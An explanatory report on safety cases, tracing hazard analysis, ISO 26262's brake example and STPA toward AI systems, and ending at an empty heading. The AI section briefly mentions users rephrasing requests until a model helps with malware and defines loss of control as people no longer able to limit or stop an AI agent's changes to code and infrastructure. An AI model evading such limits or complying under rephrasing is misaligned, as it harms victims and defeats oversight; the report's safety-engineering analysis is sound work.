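# Safety cases for AI systems: from hazard analysis to verification of the deployed system

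## Safety cases, hazards and the meaning of verification

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or operates the system normally writes the case. A reviewer, often a government regulator, reads it and decides whether the system may go into service. Nuclear power stations, chemical plants, oil platforms and railways in the United Kingdom operate under rules of this kind. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have tried to apply the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

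In the definition of a safety case, "acceptably safe" allows some remaining danger, which somebody has to judge tolerable. The claim also holds only for the stated use and environment, so a safety case for a lorry on public roads does not show that the same lorry is safe on a frozen lake.

### Origins

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, dates their use in plant design to the years after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Wilkinson (2002), then an offshore safety official in the Australian government, explains in *Safety Cases* that legislation of 1965 made them compulsory, because a nuclear plant needs a licence and an adequate safety case is a standard condition of that licence.

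Other industries followed once British thinking about regulation had changed. Older rules prescribed particular precautions, down to who must inspect a power press after a change of tools. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens recommended that the law set goals instead, and that those who create a risk take responsibility for controlling it. Two years later an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people, and in 1976 a plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin. A European directive then obliged operators of hazardous sites to write safety reports. The offshore oil industry was still outside this system in 1988, when the Piper Alpha platform exploded and 167 men died. Regulations of 1992 enacted some of the main recommendations of the inquiry into the disaster, as the UK's Health and Safety Executive notes in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety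 Case) Regulations 1992* (1995).

Rushby reports that after the UK offshore industry adopted safety cases, its reportable accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade. Much else changed offshore after Piper Alpha, so the drop cannot all be credited to safety cases. Wilkinson offers more concrete evidence. While preparing its case, one operator discovered long stretches of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent some £6 million on modifications. Wilkinson also warns that inspectors quite often find an installation to be better or worse than its safety case suggests.

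Early nuclear safety cases were narratives about a design. In the late 1970s, according to Rushby, British engineers were considering an American reactor type that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown, and they had no good way to fit computers into such a narrative. So they required an explicit argument for why the evidence was enough.

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues separately proposed safety cases for frontier AI, both citing their record in older industries. The UK's AI Security Institute began working on them the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts this history and argues that much of the older industries' practice was lost in the move to AI. In those industries, engineers start the safety case when development starts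 and maintain it until the system is retired, whereas most of the AI proposals concentrate on the decision to deploy.

### From harm to requirement

*Harm* is injury or damage, such as a child's arm broken by a motorised garage door. A *hazard* is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its environment. The door closing while somebody is in the doorway is a hazard, though the same movement hurts nobody when the doorway is empty. *Risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

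Engineers derive a *safety goal* from each hazard. This is a top-level requirement for what the whole system must prevent or keep within limits. In the door example, the goal is that the closing door must not press on a person hard enough to injure them. The goal is too general to build from, so engineers break it down into *safety requirements*, which are testable demands on the system or one of its parts. For example, a light beam across the doorway must detect an obstruction within a tenth of a second, and the motor must reverse within half a second of the signal.

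*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place. For example, the beam and its backup might both fail at once. Somebody must decide whether to accept that risk or spend more to reduce it. British regulators use the principle "as low as reasonably practicable". As Feakins and colleagues describe it, the owner of the risk may stop reducing it when further reduction would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth.

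*Hazard analysis* is the search for hazards, and engineers rarely finish it in one pass because safety measures introduce new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, give the example of an aircraft's electronics bay. Fire is a hazard there, so the designers add a fire suppression system, and then they must consider what happens when that system fails. With dozens of hazards and hundreds of requirements, people lose track of which measure addresses which hazard. The remedy is *traceability*, which means recording links that let a reader go from a hazard to the tests that address it, and back. A NASA report, *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2022), lists capturing such links as one reason to write safety arguments in a structured form.

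### Verification and validation

*Verification* is checking that a system or part meets its specified requirements. A technician who interrupts the light beam and times the response is verifying the sensor. *Safety validation* is checking the complete system in representative use to see whether the safety goals are right and the system achieves them. For the garage door, this means checking an installed door in a real garage, with the usual people, pets and clutter.

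Every part can pass its tests while the assembled door is dangerous. Suppose the beam and the motor both meet their requirements, and the beam runs 40 centimetres above the floor, as specified. A toddler lying on the floor does not break the beam, so the door comes down. No component has failed, but whoever wrote the requirement did not think of this case. Or suppose the beam is at the right height but the installer has fitted a heavier door than the motor's designers tested. The motor reverses on time, but the door's momentum carries it down another few centimetres. Here each requirement was reasonable for its part, and the danger comes from the combination.

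*System-level verification* means testing the assembled system against requirements traced to its hazards. It would reveal the problem with the heavy door immediately, but would reveal the problem with the low beam only if the testers worked from the hazard, a person in the doorway, and tried people of different sizes and postures. Testers who worked from the beam's specification would place an obstruction at 40 centimetres and record a pass.

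Aviation suggests that mistakes of the toddler kind are the more dangerous ones. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent their careers on the assurance of critical systems, divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps:

1. Describe the environment.
2. State what the system is to do.
3. Analyse the hazards.
4. Write safety requirements.
5. Validate those requirements, that is, check that they eliminate or mitigate all the hazards.
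6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify it.
8. Assemble the case.

They write that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a verification failure, and that investigators have attributed all modern aircraft failures to step 5, which may also implicate the earlier steps. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A flight-control function called MCAS could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and the safety work had not addressed how likely that sensor was to fail or what hazards a fault would create.

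The claim is sweeping, and Bloomfield and Rushby state it as a summary of industry experience, without a count of accidents. It also applies poorly to AI. Verification works in aviation because engineers understand in detail how the software behaves, and nobody has that understanding of a system that learned its behaviour from data. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the usual methods for such systems, random testing and red-teaming (in which people try to provoke bad behaviour), give very low confidence. An AI developer may therefore have both requirements that miss a hazard and tests that cannot establish whether the system meets the requirements it has.

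### One argument in two notations

Engineers usually draw the argument of a safety case as a diagram, in one of two notations. CAE stands for claims, arguments, evidence and comes from Adelard, a British safety consultancy. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a claim is a statement that can be true or false, an argument describes the approach that supports the claim, and evidence is a reference to a document such as a test report. With three claims, the garage door's case looks like this:

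- **Claim 1:** The door is acceptably safe in a family home.
  - **Argument:** Take each hazard from the hazard analysis in turn. *(The hazard analysis enters here.)*
    - **Claim 2:** The closing door does not press on a person hard enough to injure.
      - **Evidence:** Report of tests with dummies under the installed door. *(Test results enter here.)*
    - **Claim 3:** The open door does not fall when a spring breaks.
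      - **Evidence:** Report of tests in which engineers cut a spring on the installed door. *(Test results enter here.)*

Goal structuring notation, or GSN, comes from the University of York and dates from the early 1990s. It has different names and shapes for the same elements, and separate boxes for background:

- **Goal 1** (a rectangle): The door is acceptably safe in a family home.
  - **Strategy** (a parallelogram): Argue over each identified hazard.
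    - **Context:** The list of hazards in the hazard analysis. *(The hazard analysis enters here.)*
    - **Assumption** (an oval marked A): The analysis found every credible hazard.
    - **Goal 2:** The closing door does not press on a person hard enough to injure.
      - **Solution** (a circle): The dummy test report. *(Test results enter here.)*
    - **Goal 3:** The open door does not fall when a spring breaks.
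      - **Solution:** The spring test report. *(Test results enter here.)*

CAE and GSN differ mostly in emphasis. In Rushby's comparison, CAE puts more weight on the written justification of each step, while GSN puts more on the overall structure of the argument.

The assumption box contains the assumption that these two hazards are all there are. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), which maintains GSN, attaches the same assumption to a strategy in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), and defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An author who follows that example asks the reader to trust that the hazard analysis is complete, although everything below it in the argument depends on it. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a stricter form of CAE, called Assurance 2.0, in which the author would have to state the assumption as a further claim and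 support it. They also have reviewers attach *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence, such as "All the dummies were adult-sized". The author must refute each defeater or accept it as a residual risk before the case is complete.

The evidence at the bottom of the diagram needs equal care, because a bench test of the light beam and a test of the whole door go in the same kind of circle and look alike. In a worked GSN example that Rushby reproduces, for an unnamed control system, the evidence consists of a formal verification, a fault-tree analysis (which works out how individual failures could combine to cause a hazard) and records of two development processes. None of the four is a test of the complete control system. It is only a teaching example, and analysis can be better evidence for very rare failures, which might take years of testing to appear.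 Still, it shows that a GSN argument can be complete without anyone having run the system. The SCSC itself cautions that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true.

### The model and the deployed system

It is especially hard to say exactly what was tested in the case of AI, because "the system" can mean either the model or the deployed system. An *AI model* is the trained network, which for a language model takes in text and produces text. The *deployed system* is the model together with its scaffold, tools, permissions, monitors, users and overseers, as released. The *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it prompts, memory, tools and the ability to act in steps.

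The same model can pose different hazards in different deployments. Suppose a model sometimes produces a command to delete the wrong files. In a chat window, a user may notice the mistake, but inside an agent with write access to a company's servers, the same output deletes the files. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) lists scaffolding, deployment context and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) among the factors that change an AI system's risks. The components around a model can also make the system safer than the model alone. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, which are simpler components that check the main component's behaviour as it runs and that engineers can assure to a much higher standard. At the end of 2024, they found no mention of such architectures in any of the corporate or national AI safety frameworks they had examined.

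Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. This approach is hard to apply to a foundation model, which has no single environment because its developer offers it as a component for many different products. The developer cannot analyse the hazards of a hospital, a bank and a chemical plant that have yet to buy the model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this difficulty. They would leave the hazard analysis of each application to the company that builds it, and have model developers work through representative applications in full.

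The objection is much weaker when the model's developer also sells the finished product, such as a coding agent, and has chosen its tools, permissions and monitors. Even when the developer supplies only the model as a component, the developer and the customer may each test their own part thoroughly without anyone testing the model and the surrounding software together against the hazards of the place where they will run.

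The car industry has a standard for closing gaps of this sort, ISO 26262, and engineers have begun to write templates for frontier AI. People disagree about whether AI practice has an equivalent step. The dispute comes down to whether, for any given release, anyone has tested the system against its hazards when the developer claims in a safety case that it is safe to release.

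## How ISO 26262 links a hazard to tests of the finished vehicle

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the *functional safety* of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Functional safety means protecting people from hazards that arise when these systems malfunction. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the standard in 2011 for passenger cars and extended it in 2018 to lorries, buses and motorcycles. It is voluntary, but carmakers generally expect their suppliers to follow it.

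Engineers picture the process as a letter V. They work down the left arm from the whole vehicle to individual circuits and pieces of software, writing more detailed requirements at each level. Then they work up the right arm, joining the pieces together and testing each level against the requirements at the same height on the left. The steps run in this order:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
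|---|---|---|
| Item definition | A product idea, records of earlier products | A description of the system, its boundary and its surroundings |
| Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) | The item definition | A list of rated hazards |
| Safety goals | The rated hazards | Top-level requirements for the vehicle |
| Functional safety concept | The safety goals, a rough architecture | Functional safety requirements, criteria for validation |
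| Technical safety concept | The functional safety requirements | Technical safety requirements, a system design |
| Hardware and software requirements | The technical safety requirements | Detailed requirements, from which engineers build the parts |
| Integration | The finished hardware and software | A tested system inside a vehicle |
| Safety validation | The vehicle, the safety goals, the validation criteria | Evidence on whether the vehicle achieves the goals |
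| Safety case | The documents from every earlier step | An argument that the system is safe |
| Functional safety assessment | The safety case and the documents behind it | A recommendation to accept, accept with conditions or reject |
| Release for production | The safety case and the assessment | A signed release of one stated version |

### Defining the item and finding its hazards

This section uses the example of a car that brakes fully on a motorway when nobody has asked it to. The hazard and its rating come from a study by Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), who work at a research centre of the US Department of Transportation. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* applies the opening steps of ISO 26262 to an ordinary hydraulic brake with antilock braking, traction control and stability control. The two requirements and the tests below are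 invented to show how the later steps work.

An *item* is the system, or group of systems, under analysis. Under Part 3 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), engineers can start from little more than a sketch or the records of an earlier product. They must write down what the item does, where its boundary lies, which other systems it interacts with and what they assume about those systems. Becker and colleagues drew their boundary around the brake. Cruise control can send the brake a request for more pressure, so they considered faults in the transmission of that request, but not faults inside the cruise control that would make it send a wrong request. Somebody has to analyse those faults as part of another item.

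When the item is a modified version of an older one, the engineers first carry out an impact analysis. Under ISO 26262, modifications include new calibration data that change how the item behaves, fitting an unchanged brake to a different model of car, and upgrading a system next to the item. The engineers must then rework every document that the change affects, including the validation plan.

HARA starts from the item definition. *Deriving safety requirements according to ISO 26262 for complex systems*, by Frese, Hatebur and Aryus, describes HARA as a thought experiment in which analysts suppose that a failure has occurred and work out what the vehicle would do. The paper recommends a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which applies a list of guide words, such as "unintended", "late" and "more", to each function of the item. Becker and colleagues applied HAZOP to 23 functions of the brake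 and found 171 malfunctions, of which 159 could lead to a hazard. In one of them, pressure stays in the brakes after the braking request has ended.

They also used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in the control relations between parts of a system. With it they found another cause of unwanted braking, in which the control unit commands more pressure at all four wheels although neither the driver nor any other system has requested it. Combining the results of the two methods gave them nine vehicle-level hazards. The one in the illustration is "unintended vehicle deceleration".

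### Severity, exposure and controllability

The analysts rate each hazard in many driving situations, because unwanted braking is worse on a motorway than in a car park. They use three scales. *Severity* is how badly people would be hurt. *Exposure* is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. *Controllability* is how likely the driver or others nearby are to avoid the harm by reacting in time.

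| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | At least 99% of people would avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low: under 1% of driving time | At least 90% would avoid it |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium: 1% to 10% | Fewer than 90% would avoid it |
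| 4 | (none) | High: over 10% | (none) |

The percentages are guidance from an annex to Part 3. Becker and colleagues reproduce a similar guide for severity, in which S3 applies when the chance of a critical or unsurvivable injury exceeds 10%.

The analysts use the three classes to look up the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how rigorous the safety work must be. The official table has 36 cells, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, means "QM" (quality management), for which the company's normal quality procedures are enough.

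The analysts assume that the malfunction happens, however unlikely it is, and assess how bad it would be. Their assessment determines how much work the engineers must do to prevent it.

ASIL D therefore requires the top class on all three scales. Becker and colleagues gave unintended deceleration ASIL D, so they must have rated it S3, E4 and C3 in at least one of the 201 driving situations they considered. Motorway driving could be such a situation. Two cars are travelling at 130 km/h, one second (36 metres) apart. The front car suddenly brakes at 1 g, roughly the most that good tyres allow on a dry road. The driver behind takes a second and a half to react, covering 54 metres, and then brakes equally hard. Because the gap was only 36 metres, the rear car hits the front car while going about 50 km/h faster. People may die (S3), motorway driving takes up more than a tenth of many drivers'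 time (E4), and most drivers following that closely could not avoid the crash (C3).

An equally deadly hazard can get a lower rating if it arises in a rarer situation. In another example from Becker and colleagues, a driver swerves and brakes hard at high speed, and a fault prevents the stability control from helping. They rate this S3 and C3 but only E2, because drivers seldom make such manoeuvres, and the result is ASIL B. Similarly, in Schrade's dissertation on electromechanical brakes, the brake had to guarantee gentle deceleration to ASIL D, but hard deceleration generally needed only a lower level, presumably because drivers need it less often.

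Tables in the standard then rate each method of analysis or testing as highly recommended, recommended or neither, depending on the ASIL. A team that uses a method outside the table must explain why that method meets the requirement equally well.

### From the safety goal to two requirements

Each hazard rated A to D needs at least one safety goal, and the goal takes over the hazard's ASIL. Frese and colleagues advise that a goal should contain no technical details and should refer only to things that somebody can measure. Becker and colleagues wrote eight goals for their nine hazards, since one goal could cover both insufficient deceleration and a complete loss of longitudinal control. Their goal for unwanted braking is to prevent unintended deceleration under all operating conditions. As it stands, nobody could test it, because a car also slows a little when the driver lifts off the accelerator.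 They note that some manufacturers add a threshold, such as 0.2 g. With that threshold, the goal in the illustration reads: *the brake system must not slow the car by more than 0.2 g beyond what the driver or another vehicle system has requested (ASIL D).*

In the *functional safety concept*, engineers decide in general terms how to achieve the goal, and assign functional safety requirements to the parts of a rough architecture. Two requirements for the illustration might be:

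1. The control unit must reject any electronic request for braking that arrives corrupted or that comes from a system which is not active.
2. When the car slows by more than 0.2 g beyond what was requested, the brake system must release all electronically generated pressure within 200 milliseconds and warn the driver.

After the release, the driver can still brake through the hydraulic line from the pedal. Engineers call this condition a *safe state*. The 200 milliseconds come from the arithmetic above. Full braking for that long slows the car by about 7 km/h. The car behind then closes the 36-metre gap at only 2 metres per second, so its driver has about 18 seconds to react.

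Requirement 2 also creates a new danger, because the release mechanism could act during a genuine emergency stop and prevent the car from braking when it should. Becker and colleagues rated insufficient braking ASIL D as well. The engineers must therefore prevent both errors, and testing only for unwanted braking would favour a design that releases the brakes too readily.

In the procedure of Frese and colleagues, every functional safety requirement comes with the number of the safety goal it serves, a method for checking it and a criterion for passing. The 2018 text of ISO 26262 also places the criteria for safety validation in this step. Engineers so decide what counts as a pass before they have a car to test, which makes it harder to adjust the criterion to fit the result.

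The *technical safety concept* turns these general requirements into a design. In the illustration, the engineers choose an acceleration sensor, a monitoring program on the control unit and a valve that lets the pressure out. They divide the 200 milliseconds among these parts: 20 for the sensor to send a reading, 30 for the program to evaluate it and 150 for the valve to empty the line. They also specify the *hardware–software interface*, which includes the units of the sensor's readings. Each time limit then becomes a requirement on a hardware or software component.

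Hardware can also fail at random, for instance when a transistor burns out. For ASIL D, the usual target in Part 5 of the standard is that random hardware failures violate a given safety goal less than once in 100 million hours of operation, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. All the components that serve the goal share this allowance, as Frese and colleagues point out, so the carmaker must divide it among suppliers. If a million cars each ran for 400 hours a year, random failures at the limit of the target would violate the goal about four times a year across the fleet. Engineers calculate the rate from data on component failures because a test long enough to observe it directly is not feasible. The target does not cover errors in software or design, which do not occur at random. Engineers guard against those errors with the methods that the ASIL calls for.

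### Clause 7: joining the parts and testing them

The right arm of the V is in Part 4 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*. In the 2018 edition, clause 7 covers integration in three stages, and clause 8 covers safety validation. For the illustration, the tests might be as follows:

| Stage | Requirement 1: reject false requests | Requirement 2: release unwanted pressure | Earlier step that the test checks |
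|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware with software (7.4.2) | On a bench, send corrupted messages to the control unit. It must not order any pressure. | Send a signal that shows hard braking without a request. The unit must order a release within 30 ms. | Technical safety requirements and the hardware–software interface |
| Brake system (7.4.3) | On a rig with real valves, short-circuit the message line. No pressure may build up. | Force full pressure without a request. The line must be empty within 200 ms. | Technical safety concept |
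| Vehicle (7.4.4) | In a moving prototype, imitate a request from a cruise control that is switched off. The car must not brake. | Force full braking at 130 km/h on a test track. The release and the warning must follow. | Functional safety concept |
| Safety validation (clause 8) | Drive the car as a customer would, with every assistance system on. It must not brake without cause. | Trigger the fault without warning ordinary drivers. They must keep control. | Safety goals and HARA |

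Each stage can reveal mistakes that the one before it could not. On the bench, the engineers may find that the sensor outputs acceleration in g while the program is written for metres per second squared. On the rig, they may find that the valve opens too slowly when the brake fluid is cold. In the vehicle, they test the brake with the car's other systems for the first time, and may find that the cruise control repeats its request when it detects that the car has stopped braking, so that the car brakes in jerks. At this stage the engineers would also request genuine emergency stops, to check that the release mechanism does not interrupt them.

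In most of these tests, engineers deliberately cause a fault. They cannot see whether the release mechanism works while the brake is working properly, and they could drive a prototype for years without the fault occurring by chance. Becker and colleagues planned their tests in the same way, listing faults to simulate in each of two driving scenarios for unintended deceleration. They proposed eleven scenarios for the whole brake, which they described as a small fraction of what a manufacturer might need. They had no car in which to run the tests because their brake was a generic design.

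### Clause 8: validating the safety goals

According to Part 4 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), engineers integrate the item into a vehicle and then carry out safety validation there to provide evidence about the safety goals. The 2018 text keeps this order, and its Clause 8 has subclauses on the validation environment, specifying the validation, carrying it out and evaluating the results.

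Engineers may use the same car on the same track for vehicle integration and validation, but in integration they verify the car against its requirements, while in validation they may find that the requirements themselves are wrong. Suppose the brake drags at 0.15 g on an icy bend and the car spins. The deceleration is below the threshold of 0.2 g, so the release mechanism stays idle, as specified. The car meets its requirements, but the safety goal is wrong, and the team must go back to the HARA. The garage door with the badly placed light beam had the same kind of fault.

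Validation also tests the analysts' assumptions about people. The engineers in the illustration assume, based on speeds and distances, that a driver can cope with a fifth of a second of full braking, but a startled driver might jerk the steering wheel. Drivers who know about the fault in advance would give misleading results, so the test has to surprise them.

Validation has limits, because no manufacturer will trigger full braking in real motorway traffic. Engineers can observe the driver's reaction on a track, perhaps with a dummy vehicle behind, but they must rely on simulators and calculation to estimate how a tired lorry driver 20 metres back would react.

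### Keeping the links and checking them independently

Even a conventional brake requires many links. In the safety analysis that followed the HARA, Becker and colleagues identified 722 possible causes of an unsafe command. They linked each cause to the commands it could affect and each command to a hazard. They arrived at 198 functional safety requirements, from which a manufacturer would derive technical, hardware and software requirements.

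Frese and colleagues recommend keeping a single report with the planned checks and current status of every requirement. An engineer can then trace a failed valve test to the goal it puts in doubt. These links matter more because the carmaker buys many of the parts. According to Frese and colleagues, the carmaker tells the supplier what the component must do and usually lets the supplier decide how the component detects its own faults. The supplier tests the component and reports back. The carmaker still has to check that the supplier derived its detailed requirements correctly and that its tests are complete.

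A complete set of links can still lead to the wrong tests, so the standard requires *confirmation measures*, checks by people who didn't do the work. Reviewers read key documents such as the HARA, auditors examine whether the company followed its process, and an assessor judges whether the item achieves functional safety. For ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the department that developed the item, in management, resources and authority over its release. The assessor can still come from another department of the same company, so this is a weaker safeguard than review by a regulator. The review of the HARA needs the same independence whatever the ASIL. Otherwise, a team that rated a hazard too low would also face a less independent review of that rating.

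ISO lists "objective oriented confirmation measures" among the main changes in the 2018 edition. Reviewers are supposed to judge whether the work achieves the purpose of each clause, not only whether every requirement has been checked off.

The team builds the safety case by adding the results of each step. Frese and colleagues begin its argument in the functional safety concept, where they use goal structuring notation to show how the requirements together achieve each safety goal. The assessor then recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. In 2011, the assessment and the release were the last two clauses of Part 4, directly after safety validation, but ISO has since moved them to Part 2, which covers management. The person responsible signs the release document, which identifies the exact version and configuration of the item. If the team later changes the brake software,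 the release does not cover the new version, and the work starts again with an impact analysis.

### What the standard leaves out

ISO 26262 applies to malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. It does not cover a burst brake hose or a fire unless a malfunction of the electronics caused it. The standard also excludes *nominal performance*, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. Suppose the car in the illustration brakes because its radar has mistaken a metal sign for a stationary lorry. The car behind hits it just as hard, but no malfunction has occurred, because every circuit works and the software does what its designers specified. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind, and ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI components in vehicles.

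The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current, but ISO marked Part 4 for revision in July 2024. Comments on the second working draft of Part 4 closed on 3 March 2026. The draft's published scope still ends with integration testing and safety validation, and still excludes nominal performance. The twelve-week ballot on the drafts of Part 5 (hardware) and Part 10 (guidelines) has a start date of 14 October 2026. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL did not expect the new edition before 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the topics that edition needed to cover.

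### Where the chain fails in practice

Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases, so people outside the industry cannot say how often the process goes wrong, but they can see from its structure where it could.

The safety case itself is one weak point. Almost every step of ISO 26262 ends in a document, and a team under time pressure can collect these documents in a folder and call it a safety case. For the brake, the folder might contain the HARA, 198 requirements and a passed test for each, but no explanation of why those tests are enough or why a threshold of 0.2 g is safe on ice. An assessor could confirm that the folder is complete without learning whether the car is safe. Frese and colleagues draw an argument for each safety goal, which solves this problem if the argument gives reasons and does not just arrange the documents in a diagram.

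Ratings of severity, exposure and controllability are largely judgements. When Becker and colleagues rated unintended acceleration, one analyst rated controllability in a motorway situation as C2 and another rated it as C3, and they never agreed. A difference of one class changes the ASIL by one letter, so a disagreement of this size can decide between ASIL C and ASIL D.

Exposure is easy to underestimate because it depends on where people drive. Becker and colleagues put icy roads, standing water and gravel in class E1, and left them out because similar situations on wet or snowy roads would have a higher rating. That is reasonable for the United States as a whole, but E1 would be wrong for ice if a car were sold mainly in northern Norway. For a hazard rated S3 and C3, changing the exposure class from E1 to E4 raises the rating from ASIL A to ASIL D. Analysts can also lower the exposure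 by describing situations too narrowly. Motorway driving makes up much of driving time, but motorway driving at night, in rain, on a bend and in heavy traffic makes up very little. The standard forbids descriptions so detailed that they lower the ASIL inappropriately, but it takes a careful reviewer to notice them. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, paid for the brake study and also supported research on hybrid cars to find ways to improve the standard's approach to risk assessment.

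A rating may also depend on an assumption about another system. Becker and colleagues explain that a sudden sideways movement can get a lower ASIL as a brake hazard than as a steering hazard, because a driver with a faulty brake can still steer. Analysts rating the steering hazard likewise assume that the brakes work. Both assumptions are wrong if one fault, for example in a shared power supply, disables both the brake electronics and the steering. Part 9 of the standard calls for an analysis of such dependent failures, but the brake team has to know what the steering team assumed.

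The most serious failure is to miss a hazard altogether, because it then gets no safety goal, requirement or test, and the records still look complete. Using several methods helps. In the brake study, HAZOP found a hazard that STPA had not: the car may roll the wrong way on a slope if the electronics fail while they are holding it there. STPA drew attention to cases in which the driver and an assistance system give the brake conflicting commands. *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems* (Becker, Brewer and colleagues) recommends using the two methods independently for this reason. If both produce the same hazards, the analysts can be more confident in the list. Any difference shows them something that one method missed.

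Both methods still start from a description of what the system does. For a hydraulic brake, engineers could list 23 functions and be fairly sure that they had them all. But Becker and colleagues caution that their list of 171 malfunctions is not exhaustive, and that the result depends on how the analysts defined the item, how they understood the guide words and how good their judgement was.

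## Hazard analysis for AI systems

Engineers cannot list every function of a general-purpose language model, as they can for a hydraulic brake. The same model may summarise a contract, write software and advise a nurse on a dose, and its developer learns of many uses only after release. This makes hazards harder to find and to rate on the scales that carmakers use.

### Why severity, exposure and controllability are hard to rate

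If a chatbot gives wrong instructions for mixing two cleaning chemicals, the error hurts nobody when the user is writing a novel, but it may kill somebody when a school caretaker follows the instructions. A developer who does not know how the chatbot will be used can rate severity by the worst case, but then most hazards get the top class and the rating no longer helps to set priorities.

Hazard analysis for cars measures exposure as a share of driving time. A general-purpose model has no equivalent measure, and its pattern of use changes whenever a customer builds a new product on it. Low rates can also mislead. If a model gave dangerous advice in one conversation in a million and held 100 million conversations a day, it would give such advice 100 times a day. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale.

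Hostile users make exposure and controllability hard to rate. An icy bend is no more likely to appear when a car's brakes fail, but a criminal who wants help with malware will rephrase the request until the model complies. They deliberately create a situation that almost never arises in ordinary use. Controllability assumes a driver who wants to avoid the crash, but here the user wants the harm, and the victim may not know that anything is happening.

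An analyst can reduce these difficulties by choosing one deployment with known users and tools. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) did so for a coding agent inside a generic AI company in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, but still declined to rank its hazards. They thought that estimating severity and likelihood without data on how often things go wrong, which companies do not publish, would give a false impression of precision. For cyberattacks, they note, analysts have a standard way to break an attack into steps and decades of information about attackers. Nothing similar exists for *loss of control*, which the paper defines as people no longer being able to reliably limit, check, reverse or stop an AI system's changes to a company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm.

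### STPA step by step

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the brake study used alongside HAZOP, does not require probabilities. It is based on the observation that an accident can happen even when no part has failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the engines as soon as sensors on the legs registered a touchdown. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but the software's requirements did not include it, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems, where every component may operate properly while conditions around the system still lead to a loss.

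Leveson and Thomas explain the method with the automatic brake of an airliner. The analysts first agree with the stakeholders on the *losses*, outcomes the stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death or injury. Then they list the hazards, which in STPA must be states of the whole system, such as an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and naming no components in them, because an analyst who writes "brake failure" has already settled on one cause and may overlook others. Inverting a hazard gives a *safety constraint*, which resembles a safety goal in ISO 26262. In this example, the constraint is that the aircraft must keep its distance from objects on the ground.

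Next, the analysts draw the *control structure*, a diagram that shows what each person or component commands. The flight crew arms the automatic brake, and the brake's control unit commands the wheel brakes, while feedback runs in the opposite direction. Each controller also has a *process model*, which is its information about the state of whatever it controls. The control unit needs information on whether the aircraft has landed, which it can get from switches that respond to weight on the wheels. People and software appear in the same diagram, so the analysts examine a pilot's decision in the same way as a computer's command.

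For each command in the diagram, they look for *unsafe control actions*, meaning contexts in which the command, or its absence, leads to a hazard. There are four kinds:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the automatic brake |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No braking after landing, although the crew armed the brake |
| The controller gives it | Braking during a normal take-off |
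| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts too long after touchdown |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Analysts keep an unsafe control action on the list even when a backup exists, because the backup may fail too. They then turn each unsafe control action into a constraint on the controller. For example, the control unit must not brake during a normal take-off.

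The last step is to find *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen or why a safe command might have no effect. Leveson and Thomas describe an accident in which an aircraft's wheels slid over a very wet runway. The software detected landings partly by the spin of the wheels, so it missed this one and prevented the pilots from using reverse thrust. The same mistake could stop an automatic brake from engaging. Engineers might respond by requiring the control unit to detect a landing on a flooded runway and by adding a test in which the wheels do not spin. For traceability, each item in the analysis lists the numbers of the items it came from.

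*From Silos to Systems* (2024) argues that analysts must adapt the method for AI systems, because their capabilities can be probabilistic and distributed, which makes their hazards harder to predict. Carlucci and colleagues, however, used the standard procedure unchanged and had no trouble, possibly because they worked at a high level of abstraction, with the whole coding agent as a single box in the diagram.

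### An AI research agent

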